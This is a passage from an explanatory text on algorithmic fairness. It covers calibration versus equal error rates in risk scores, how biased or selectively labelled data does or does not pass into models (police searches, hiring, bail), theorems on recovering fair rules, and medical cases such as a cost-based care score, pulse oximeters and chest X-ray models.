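Lippert-Rasmussen offers a different objection to calibration in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. In ordinary settings such as hiring, he argues, people do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different. The hiring example seems less clear than he takes it to be. If women went on to do better work than men with the same interview score, many people would conclude that the interviewers had undervalued the women.

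The best argument for equal error rates is based on the harm a wrong flag does to a person. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. In Broward that gap was 21 percentage points. If a flag added ten months in custody, black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two months longer there, on average, than their white counterparts, even if the score were calibrated. Nathan Srebro, who co-authored the definition of equalized odds, told ProPublica that one group was "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

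Defenders of calibration can reply that equalizing error rates also harms people. Under Chouldechova's rearranged scores, 69% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest, so courts would in effect be detaining white defendants on weaker evidence. At some levels of risk, a white defendant would stay in jail while a black defendant with the same risk went home, and it would be hard to justify this to the white defendant by pointing to averages. Collecting better information, where possible, avoids this choice because it can reduce wrong flags without treating people with the same risk differently.

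Where a choice remains, it should depend on what the flag is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. That is a sensible starting point, though each choice still leaves some people worse off. The same score can also have different consequences depending on how it is used. Chouldechova cites the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, used by US federal probation officers, as a case where a high score is meant to bring help in reducing risk. A wrong flag there may waste an officer's time, but it does not lead to detention.

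## Must a model trained on biased data be biased?

A model trained on biased data need not be biased. In some settings, a model becomes more lenient towards a group when the officials who produced its data were harsher to that group. In others, a suitable training method recovers exactly the rule that clean data would have given. In still others, the bias passes into the model. The outcome depends on how the bias entered the records and on what developers train the model to predict.

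### How police searches can reverse a bias

Rambachan and Roth build their argument on a model of police searches, in which an officer estimates the chance that a pedestrian is carrying contraband, such as drugs or an illegal weapon. The officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses c from each search, so an unbiased officer searches everyone whose risk is at least c. An officer with the bias economists call taste-based discrimination also gains τ from searching members of group B (African Americans in the paper), and so searches them once their risk reaches c − τ.

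The records don't show whether a person had contraband unless the officer searched that person, which makes this a case of selective labels. They also leave out some of what the officer saw, such as nervous behaviour.

Suppose half of group B has a 60% risk of carrying contraband and the other half has a 20% risk. The officer can tell the two halves apart by their behaviour, but nothing in the records distinguishes them. If c is 50%, an unbiased officer searches only the 60% half, and a model trained on the results of those searches estimates a 60% risk for every member of B. If τ is then raised to 30 percentage points, the officer searches everyone in B and finds contraband on 40% of them, so the model's estimate falls to 40%. This is called bias reversal, because the officer's bias against B lowers the model's estimate of B's risk.

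The same searches can also produce bias inheritance. This can happen if a developer trains the model to predict the officer's decision to search, much as some hiring tools learn to predict whom managers hired. It can also happen if the developer keeps everyone in the data and counts people officers didn't search as innocent.

| What the model predicts for group B | Unbiased officer | Biased officer | Result |
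|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, learned from searched people only | 60% | 40% | Reversal |
| The decision to search | 50% | 100% | Inheritance |
| Contraband found, with unsearched people counted as innocent | 30% | 40% | Inheritance |

The directions of these effects do not depend on the numbers chosen. Lowering the risk threshold for a search adds lower-risk people to the searched group, so the group's average risk cannot rise, and the numbers of searches and finds cannot fall. Rambachan and Roth show that all three results also hold when officers make random errors in judging risk, under some conditions on the errors.

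A model can reverse the officer's bias and still be inaccurate. Suppose group A has the same mix of 60% and 20% risks as B, and the officer is unbiased towards A's members. The model then gives A a risk of 60% and B a risk of 40%, although the true average is 40% in both. If the police searched everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%, they would search all of A and none of B. The average for B is correct in this example only because the most biased officer searches everyone in B, which removes the selection. The inherited 40% in the last row of the table is also correct, while the 30% from the unbiased officer is too low.

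In hiring, prejudice produces fewer labels rather than more, but reversal can still occur. Suppose half of B's applicants have an 80% chance of doing well in a job and half have a 40% chance. If a manager hires all of them, the data will show the true success rate of 60%. A prejudiced manager who requires at least a 70% chance from members of B hires only the better half, so the model learns a rate of 80%. The prejudice makes the model more favourable to B but less accurate. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a reversing model with an inheriting one in this setting and finds that the reversing model is better for the firm up to a certain level of prejudice and worse beyond it.

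Bail decisions have the same structure. A judge biased against B releases only its safest members, so a model trained on released defendants will tend to underestimate the risk of B's other members. If the police also arrest members of B more readily for the same behaviour, that label bias raises the estimate. Rambachan and Roth set this problem aside by assuming that contraband records are correct, which would not hold if officers planted evidence or ignored it.

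They tested their results with data from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police recorded more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They used some of the searches of black and white pedestrians to build a model of who was carrying contraband, based on the officers' stated reasons for each stop and on age, sex, build, time and place. They then used this model to simulate officers with different degrees of bias on the remaining searches, treating some of those searches as if they had never happened. They kept half of the searches each time, but varied the share of kept searches that were of African Americans from 80% to 95%. Finally, they trained new models without the officers' stated reasons.

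As the simulated bias grew, a model trained only on searched people placed fewer African Americans in the top half of predicted risk. Models trained to predict the search itself, or trained with unsearched people counted as innocent, placed more of them there. The simulation shows that the effect can occur with realistic features, but not that real bias in New York would have reversed itself, because the researchers created the bias and started from searches that officers had already chosen to make.

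Medical datasets can label every untested patient as healthy, much as unsearched people are counted as innocent. When doctors test some groups less than others, this leads to what Chang and Wiens (2024) call disparate censorship in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. The labels are then biased in the same way as in the earlier example of painkiller prescriptions, and a model that fits them will underestimate the less-tested group's need for care.

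### How much bias passes into the model

A model can treat a group differently only if its inputs reveal, at least partly, who belongs to it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, turn this into a formula for label bias. They measure a model's bias with a counterfactual swap test, in which they change the names, pronouns and other signs of sex in an application and compare the predicted scores. If the error in the labels depends only on sex, then

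gap with biased labels = gap with true labels + (average label error for men − average label error for women) × shift in the estimated probability of being male.

The shift is how much the swap from female to male raises the probability, estimated from the model's inputs, that the applicant is a man. If the inputs contain no information about sex, the shift is zero and the swap test detects none of the label error.

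They tried this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the truth, then on average added b points to men's scores and subtracted b points from women's. The models did not receive sex as an input, but they did receive embeddings (numerical summaries) of the application texts, from which another model could identify sex almost perfectly. The shift was 0.91, so with b = 1 the biased labels should add 2 × 0.91 = 1.8 points to the gap in favour of men. The measured gaps broadly followed the formula. At b = 2.5, a programme that admitted the top 20% by predicted score would have accepted almost no women.

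With true labels, there was still a gap of about 0.64 points in favour of women, though with a wide margin of error. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some qualities that mattered for admission and were more common among women, so the model used signs of sex as a proxy for those qualities. A model can therefore fail a swap test even when its labels are unbiased, and a failed test does not by itself identify the cause.

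A swap test can also miss a harm, as in the example of the red cars. If women do more public service and the labels underrate women, a model may give public service too little weight, whatever name is on the application.

Medical images show a similar pattern. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) describes models trained on data in which a random 25% of the sick patients in one group were relabelled as healthy. Where the images gave few clues to group membership, the mislabelled group was mostly unharmed because the model learned the correct pattern from the other group's records. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further where the clues were strong.

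Reversal also requires clues to race. If a model for police searches cannot infer race well, a biased officer's searches of lower-risk members of B also lower the model's predictions for members of A with similar features. Rambachan and Roth show that the gap between the groups can then move in either direction.

The kind of bias in the data also matters. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which mislabelling the disadvantaged group's positive cases widened the gap in true positive rates much more than under-representation did. Mislabelling only 20% of those cases had a sizable effect.

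### Recovering the best rule from biased records

A model can avoid inheriting label bias even when it knows everyone's group. Blum and Stangl prove this for training under equal opportunity, where the developer considers only rules with the same true positive rate in both groups and chooses the one with the fewest errors. Both the true positive rates and the errors are measured on the biased records, because the developer has no others.

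The theorem assumes that each group has a best possible rule for deciding whom to accept, and the rules may differ. (If the same rule were best for both, the developer could learn it from group A alone.) It also assumes that the two rules accept the same share p of their groups, and that each is wrong about a share η of people, with the errors spread evenly. These assumptions imply equal base rates.

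Group A's records are correct. Group B makes up a share r of the population. The dataset includes a share β₊ of group B's true positives and a share β₋ of its true negatives, and a share ν of the included positives are labelled negative. Whether a person is left out or mislabelled depends only on their group, their true outcome and chance. The dataset is large enough that chance variation does not matter.

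Under these assumptions, training under equal opportunity finds the best rule for both groups if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality means that the best rule makes fewer errors on the biased records than rejecting everyone would, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone would. These two comparisons are enough because the proof reduces every other rule that meets the constraint to a blend of the best rule with one of these two extremes.

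For example, suppose a hospital wants to find patients who need extra care. Group B is 1/4 of the data, the noise η is 0.2, nobody is missing and half of B's positives are mislabelled. If the best rule accepts half of each group, 2,000 patients produce these records:

| | Patients | Truly need care | Recorded as needing care | Recorded as not needing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, best rule accepts | 750 | 600 | 600 | 150 |
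| A, best rule rejects | 750 | 150 | 150 | 600 |
| B, best rule accepts | 250 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| B, best rule rejects | 250 | 50 | 25 | 225 |

A model trained without constraints rejects everyone in group B. Even among the members of B whom the best rule accepts, negative labels outnumber positive ones by 150 to 100, so rejecting them results in 50 fewer recorded errors.

With the constraint, rejecting everyone in B no longer reduces total errors. A rule that does this has a true positive rate of zero in B, so it must also reject everyone in A, which adds 450 errors in A and removes only 50 in B. Accepting everyone would add 650 errors in total. The best rule meets the constraint because its recorded true positive rate is 80% in both groups (600 of 750 in A and 100 of 125 in B). Mislabelling removed half of B's positives from both the accepted and the rejected patients, so B's rate did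 not change.

The left-hand sides of the two inequalities are 0.40 and 0.65. Both are above zero, so the constrained optimum is the true optimum. The first would still be 0.20 if 99% of B's positives were mislabelled, although a real dataset would then need to be enormous. The theorem's conditions can fail if B is large and outcomes are hard to predict. With B at 60% of the data, noise of 0.3 and half of B's positives mislabelled, the first left-hand side is −0.02, and the model trained under the constraint rejects everybody.

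In the example, the recovered rule accepts 50% of each group. Measured against the truth, it has a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 20% and a positive predictive value of 80% in both groups. It therefore satisfies all three of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, despite the biased training data. At least in theory, then, "bias in, bias out" does not always hold.

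Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity but recovers the best rule in fewer cases. It can do so when the data suffer from under-representation, under the same condition as equal opportunity, but not when they suffer from mislabelling. In the records above, the best rule's false positive rate is 20% in A (150 of 750) and appears to be 40% in B (150 of 375), because mislabelled patients who need care are counted as false positives. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates, so it excludes the best rule.

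Demographic parity fails under under-representation. If half of B's positives drop out, there is no noise and the best rule accepts half of each population, then that rule accepts only a third of B's remaining records. Blum and Stangl seem to be mistaken in saying that demographic parity also fails under mislabelling. Changing labels does not change the share of patients whom a rule accepts, so in the hospital example the best rule still satisfies demographic parity and still has the fewest recorded errors among the rules that do. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) also finds that rules trained on mislabelled records to satisfy demographic parity or equal true positive rates can still satisfy them on clean data.

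Reweighting gives B's recorded positives more weight until they make up the same share of B as positives do of A. It works when only one of the two biases is present. In the hospital example, each positive in B would count three times, and 300 weighted positives would outnumber the 150 negatives among the people the best rule accepts.

But reweighting can fail when the two biases occur together. Suppose B has 800 members, of whom 200 are positive, as in A, and there is no noise. If two thirds of the negatives drop out of the data and half of the positives are mislabelled, 100 recorded positives remain among 400 people. The recorded positive rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. Because half of the 200 true positives are now labelled negative, slightly more mislabelling would lead the model to reject them all. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule in this case if the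 two inequalities hold.

### Where recovery breaks down

The assumption of equal accepted shares is essential. Suppose the best rule accepts 50% of group A and 25% of group B, with noise still at 0.2. The true positive rates are then

A: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80,

B: (0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57.

The constraint excludes the best rule, even if every record is correct. To equalize the rates, the developer would have to accept some people in B whom the best rule rejects, reject some people in A whom it accepts, or do both. Whether that is desirable is a moral question.

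Mislabelling that depends on a patient's features can cause the same failure. In the hospital example, 125 of B's true positives get a negative label. If the best rule accepts all 125 of these patients, its recorded true positive rate in B would fall from 80% to 60% (75 of 125), and the constraint would exclude it. Doctors may well miss some presentations of a disease more often than others, so assuming that mislabelling doesn't depend on patients' features is a strong assumption in medicine.

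*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) shows that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting. The inequalities remain sufficient when the noise varies from person to person, as long as it never exceeds some limit δ below one half and δ replaces η.

The next extension drops the assumptions about noise and allows any pattern of risk, but compares the result with a rule that may decline to predict. If declining counts as 0.2 of an error (δ = 0.2), the best such rule makes predictions only for people with a risk of at most 20% or at least 80%. If that rule satisfies equal opportunity and the same inequalities hold, a model trained under equal opportunity makes the same predictions for all these people. The result guarantees nothing for people with risks between 20% and 80%, who include many patients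 and defendants.

Developers often use only simple models, which may not include the best rule. For this case, Sharma and Deshpande require that the best available rule remain the best when the risks change slightly, by an amount that depends on a number ε. Recovery then works only with much less bias. If ε = 0.05, group B makes up 20% of the population and nobody is missing from the data, recovery works if at most 25% of B's positives are mislabelled. All of these extensions require the best rule to be fair by the chosen definition, so none of them helps when the groups truly differ in the way that the constraint forbids.

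Their proofs use the fact that these biases preserve the order of people's risks within a group. Mislabelling half of B's positives turns a risk of 80% into a recorded risk of 40%, and a risk of 20% into 10%. People at higher risk still have higher recorded risks, so the developer only has to find the right threshold for B. But Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to be fair?* that many different biases, each with its own correct threshold, could have produced the same records, so nobody can determine the right threshold without prior information.

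### What biased data cannot reveal

Suppose that 10% of group B has a recorded diagnosis. Perhaps 10% have the disease and doctors diagnosed every case. Or perhaps 20% have it and doctors missed half. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, explain why more detailed records need not settle the matter. If no healthy person gets a diagnosis, and every sick person in a group has the same chance of getting one, then for features x and group g

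P(L = 1 | x, g) = P(Y = 1 | x, g) × P(L = 1 | Y = 1, g).

The data reveal only the product on the left. Doubling the first factor and halving the second leaves it unchanged. For instance, let half of group B have a symptom, with recorded rates of 18% among those who have it and 2% among the rest:

| | True risk with the symptom | True risk without it | Base rate | Share of cases diagnosed | Recorded rate |
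|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 18% | 2% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Half the cases missed | 36% | 4% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Every possible dataset of symptoms and diagnoses is equally likely in both cases. Any method that uses only the dataset, however large the sample or powerful the model, will therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in at least one.

The same holds for fairness. Suppose group A has a base rate of 20% and complete records, and a model gives group B half of A's average risk. The model is correct if B's true base rate is 10%, but it underestimates B's risk by half if the true rate is 20%. An audit that uses the same records will produce the same results in either case. The recovery theorem does not solve this problem, because it assumes equal base rates, which here means assuming that B's rate is 20%.

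The data can still rule out some true rates. Assuming again that all cases in B had the same chance of diagnosis, if 70% of B's patients with a certain symptom were diagnosed, doctors must have diagnosed at least 70% of B's true cases. A recorded base rate of 10% would then mean a true rate of at most about 14%.

Favier and colleagues use this kind of reasoning on an invented dataset of job candidates. A favourable label went to 71% of the men and 27% of the women, but to two thirds of the women with doctorates. If random mislabelling were the only bias, the true rate for women could be at most 41%, while the true rate for men would have to be 71%, because all the men with doctorates got the favourable label and none of the men with only a bachelor's degree did. The data therefore contradict the assumption of equal base rates. They are compatible with the assumption that men and women with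 the same degree are equally qualified, since at every level of education the women's recorded rate is two thirds of the men's. They don't prove it, however, because the records would look the same if men really were better qualified at each level.

Telling the two scenarios apart requires information from outside the records. The most direct source is a random sample of people whose true outcomes are known. If a hospital tested 1,000 randomly chosen members of group B, it would expect to find about 100 cases in the first scenario and 200 in the second. A reliable estimate of the share of cases that doctors miss would also be enough.

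A separate data source can help if it does not share the bias. For disease, Shanmugam and Pierson mention death registries. For crime, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Surveys also have errors, since people may not report their crimes truthfully.

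Knowing how groups compare can replace a measurement. Shanmugam and Pierson assume that patients with the same symptoms have the same risk in every group. Under that assumption, if 36% of patients with a symptom have a diagnosis in group A and 18% in group B, doctors must be diagnosing B's cases half as often. We can then calculate how common the disease is in B relative to A, but not how common it is in either group, because doctors may be missing many of A's cases too. The method suits conditions that doctors often miss, such as intimate partner violence, where they diagnose only about 25% of true cases by one estimate. If the assumption is false, the correction can introduce a new error.

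Random assignment of cases to decision-makers can supply the information that selective labels leave out. If a judge received a random share of cases and released everyone, her defendants' outcomes would show how often all defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) estimates this rate from New York City records from 2008 to 2013, when bail judges were assigned almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place. Judges released 72% of defendants overall, but some released 85% or more. The researchers measured how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended that trend to a release rate of 100%.

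In one study, a conventional model gave black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, a difference of about 8%. Correcting for selection made the model more accurate but barely changed this gap. A further adjustment to the inputs removed it, and the final model had a mean squared error 12.1% below that of the conventional one. The selection correction assumes that the trend across judges continues beyond the most lenient ones. It also leaves any bias in arrests uncorrected, since new arrests count as misconduct.

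When no outside information is available, an analyst can still calculate how much the conclusions depend on what is unknown. Fogliato and colleagues do this for COMPAS by supposing that some white defendants reoffended without being arrested. They treat black defendants' arrest records as exact and rule out wrongful arrests, which they admit is implausible. In Broward County, the two groups' reoffending rates would be equal if about 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested.

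Applied to ProPublica's counts, the bounds put the false positive rate for white defendants between 5% and 29%, depending on whether COMPAS had flagged the hidden reoffenders. The rate for black defendants was 45%, so the gap ProPublica reported would remain. Northpointe's defence would be less secure, because the positive predictive value for white defendants, recorded as 59%, could be as high as 94%, compared with 63% for black defendants.

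## How does biased data harm patients, and what has fixed it?

Hospitals can often get information that their biased records lack by taking blood samples, asking patients how much pain they are in, or checking diagnoses instead of bills. Researchers have used such information to expose a model's bias in several cases, and to reduce it in some of them. The best-known case is a score that US health systems use to decide who gets extra care.

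### Predicting cost instead of illness

Care-management programmes give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score of this type. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

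The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was meant to predict a patient's need for care, and was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year as a proxy.

The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The score was close to calibrated for cost within groups. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the score was a poor measure of health. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

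The reason is that care for black patients costs $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including discrimination by doctors, lower trust in the health system, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. This is label bias, because cost understates need more for black patients than for white patients. The more accurately a model predicts cost, the more closely it reproduces that error.

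Some common fairness checks would have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so the score flagged them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Anyone testing for demographic parity would have concluded that the score favoured black patients. Black patients were flagged more often because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, but they were still flagged less often than their health warranted.

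The researchers estimated the shortfall by simulating a score without the health gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised black patients' share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

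| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the black share. The new model forecast total cost less accurately but was almost as good at finding patients with avoidable costs. The black share was still well below the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual health, while a model has to forecast it from the previous year's claims.

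Doctors had the final say on most enrolments but did little to correct the score's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health among them had been picked.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients with commercial insurance. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training method but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

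A better label therefore removed most of the measured bias, without a special fairness algorithm or data from more patients. The model's inputs already included diagnoses. The developers needed to predict a measure of health, and to know that spending depends on access to care as well as illness.

The 84% may be too optimistic, though, because a count of chronic conditions can also be biased. If doctors miss more illnesses in black patients, the count understates their needs and the remaining gap is larger than it looks. Laboratory results partly protect against this error because a blood sugar reading does not depend on whether a doctor wrote down "diabetes", but somebody still has to order the test. Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, but neither cost nor the number of conditions measures benefit.

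The repair also didn't spread through the industry by itself. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, though he gave no number, and that many algorithms that predict cost were still sold as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs". He wanted public insurance programmes to pay for an algorithm only if its developers say plainly what it predicts, and to have its accuracy checked for each group on independent data. Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such checks free of charge. In his *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (2025), he also argued that AI can lower the cost of healthcare and improve its quality. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, writes that US health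 systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

Choosing the wrong label for an algorithm to predict may be a more common problem than training it on data that leaves out a group of patients. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which draws on the same research, calls the first problem "far more common". This claim is based on the experience of one research team that looked for this fault in particular, not on a survey of the algorithms in use.

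### Learning from patients instead of radiologists

Labels based on doctors' judgements can also be biased. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the radiologists' grades might miss damage that causes pain. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*.

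Radiologists usually grade these X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which is based on features such as bony spurs and narrowing of the joint. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. A neural network trained to predict these grades would at best reproduce them, including any omissions. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays, with 2,877 people in the training set and another 1,295 in the validation set.

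They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain disappeared when they compared patients with equal severity. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's scores for 43%. If black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 among those with the same network score. The network's scores also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the radiologists' grades did.

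The improvement came partly from a better label and partly from correcting under-representation in the training set. When the researchers trained the network on a less diverse set of the same size, it predicted pain less accurately and explained less of the gaps. Both corrections required outside information: patients' own reports for the label, and X-rays from a varied group of people for the training set.

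Reported pain may also be biased. Two people with the same damage may describe it differently, and depression or poor access to painkillers can make the same knee hurt more. The network's only input is the X-ray, which limits how much of this bias it can learn but doesn't rule it out. Neural networks can often recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. If this one did, it could give black patients higher scores simply because they report more pain, and it would then seem to explain the gap without having found any damage.

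Testing the scores only on black patients would be a useful check. If the scores still predict pain, the network has found more than a sign of race, although this would not reveal how much of the 43% comes from real damage. A clinical trial would provide better evidence. Doctors could treat knees with a high network score but a low radiologist's grade and see whether the pain goes away. The answer matters because severity grades influence who gets a knee replacement, and surgery is much more likely to help if the cause of the pain is in the knee.

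### Oxygen readings that depend on skin tone

A model with a perfect label can still treat a group badly if its data about that group is wrong. Pulse oximeters are a clear medical example. These devices clip onto a finger, shine red and infrared light through it, and estimate blood oxygen from the light that gets through. Manufacturers calibrate the estimate by testing volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so a calibration that works for people with light skin may be wrong for people with dark skin.

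In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings of blood oxygen with arterial blood tests taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which doctors tend to find reassuring, the true level was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of readings for black patients and 3.6% for white patients.

Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, these inflated readings contributed to delays in recognising that black and Hispanic patients were eligible for treatment, and that doctors sometimes never recognised it.

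When an oximeter reads too high, a model that uses the reading can also underestimate how ill the patient is. *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning under Counterfactual Thinking* (Martins, Matos and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by training pairs of models that were identical except that one used the oximeter reading and the other used the result of the arterial blood test. The dataset contained more than 160,000 pairs of measurements. Among patients whose oximeter read more than 3 points too high, the model that predicted death in hospital had a true positive rate of 63% with the blood test and 59% with the oximeter. The loss is modest, presumably because the model also uses other signs of illness, such as laboratory results, which a simple alarm based on the oximeter alone lacks.

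If the oximeter also supplies the label, a test on the same records cannot reveal the oximeter's error. For example, a model trained to predict oximeter readings below 90% could predict every reading correctly and still miss patients whose true oxygen level was low.

More readings from the same devices would have the same error. Giving the model the patient's race might let it correct the error on average, but race is a crude substitute for skin tone, and the error also varies between devices and between patients with similar skin. Arterial blood tests provide the missing information, but they are invasive, so doctors mostly order them for patients they are already worried about. The paired measurements therefore come mostly from those patients, a problem called selective labels, and a correction that works in intensive care may not work for people at home.

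Laboratory tests on volunteers avoid that selection. In 2013, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance recommended testing an oximeter on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. With only two people, a manufacturer can hardly distinguish an effect of skin tone from ordinary variation. In January 2025 the FDA proposed raising the minimum to 150 people with a wide range of skin tones, which should make it much easier to tell good devices from bad ones. But hospitals will still own many older oximeters, and models trained on past readings will keep whatever errors those readings contained.

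### Chest X-rays and missing patients

Under-representation is the kind of bias that more data is most likely to fix. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained chest X-ray models on different mixtures of men and women. Models trained mostly on one sex were less accurate for the other, and balanced training data largely removed the problem. Because the researchers controlled the mixture, they could be confident that it caused the difference.

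In real datasets the cause is harder to identify. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the models reported "no finding" for patients who were ill (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, 2021). This happened more often for women, black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The rate was higher still for some people in two of these groups, such as black women. A false "no finding" is particularly harmful if a hospital uses the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first.

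Patients missing from the training data are only one possible explanation. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so mistakes by either could have caused label bias. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that differences between the groups in the datasets, including how common each disease was, make such gaps hard to interpret. As with COMPAS, a single threshold can miss a larger share of true cases in the group with the lower base rate, even if the score is calibrated within groups. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found that making the groups in the test data more similar removed some, but not all, of the racial differences in error rates.

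A black woman with an undiagnosed collapsed lung is harmed even if the gap in missed diagnoses comes from her group's low base rate. But the cause of the gap affects the remedy, because more data of the same kind won't close a gap that comes from base rates or bad labels.

### Race as a shortcut

A shortcut is a clue that helps a model predict the label in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. Race could be such a clue. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays very accurately, although radiologists cannot. The networks could do this even when the images were heavily degraded. A model can therefore infer race from an X-ray, much as it can from a postcode.

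A model that can recognise a patient's race may not rely on it to make a diagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a connection between the two in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained models on chest X-rays from several hospitals, and on images of skin and eyes. They measured how easily another model could predict a patient's race, sex or age from each model's internal features. Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. This suggests that they used it as a shortcut, although the correlation doesn't prove that the encoding caused the gaps. The result fits the earlier finding that mislabelled X-rays do more harm when the images reveal who belongs to the mislabelled group.

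Some of the clues to race may have little to do with the body. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, found that technical differences in how hospitals took and processed chest x-rays helped models predict race. For instance, a hospital might use a portable machine more often for one group, perhaps because its members arrive sicker. Adjusting for these differences reduced the underdiagnosis gap. The adjustment used outside information about how each image was made and didn't require knowing anyone's race.

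### Fairness at one hospital and the next

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model that is fair at one hospital stays fair at another. Methods that discourage shortcuts closed much of the gap between groups, with little loss of accuracy, on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. But the models that were fairest for these patients were often not the fairest at other hospitals.

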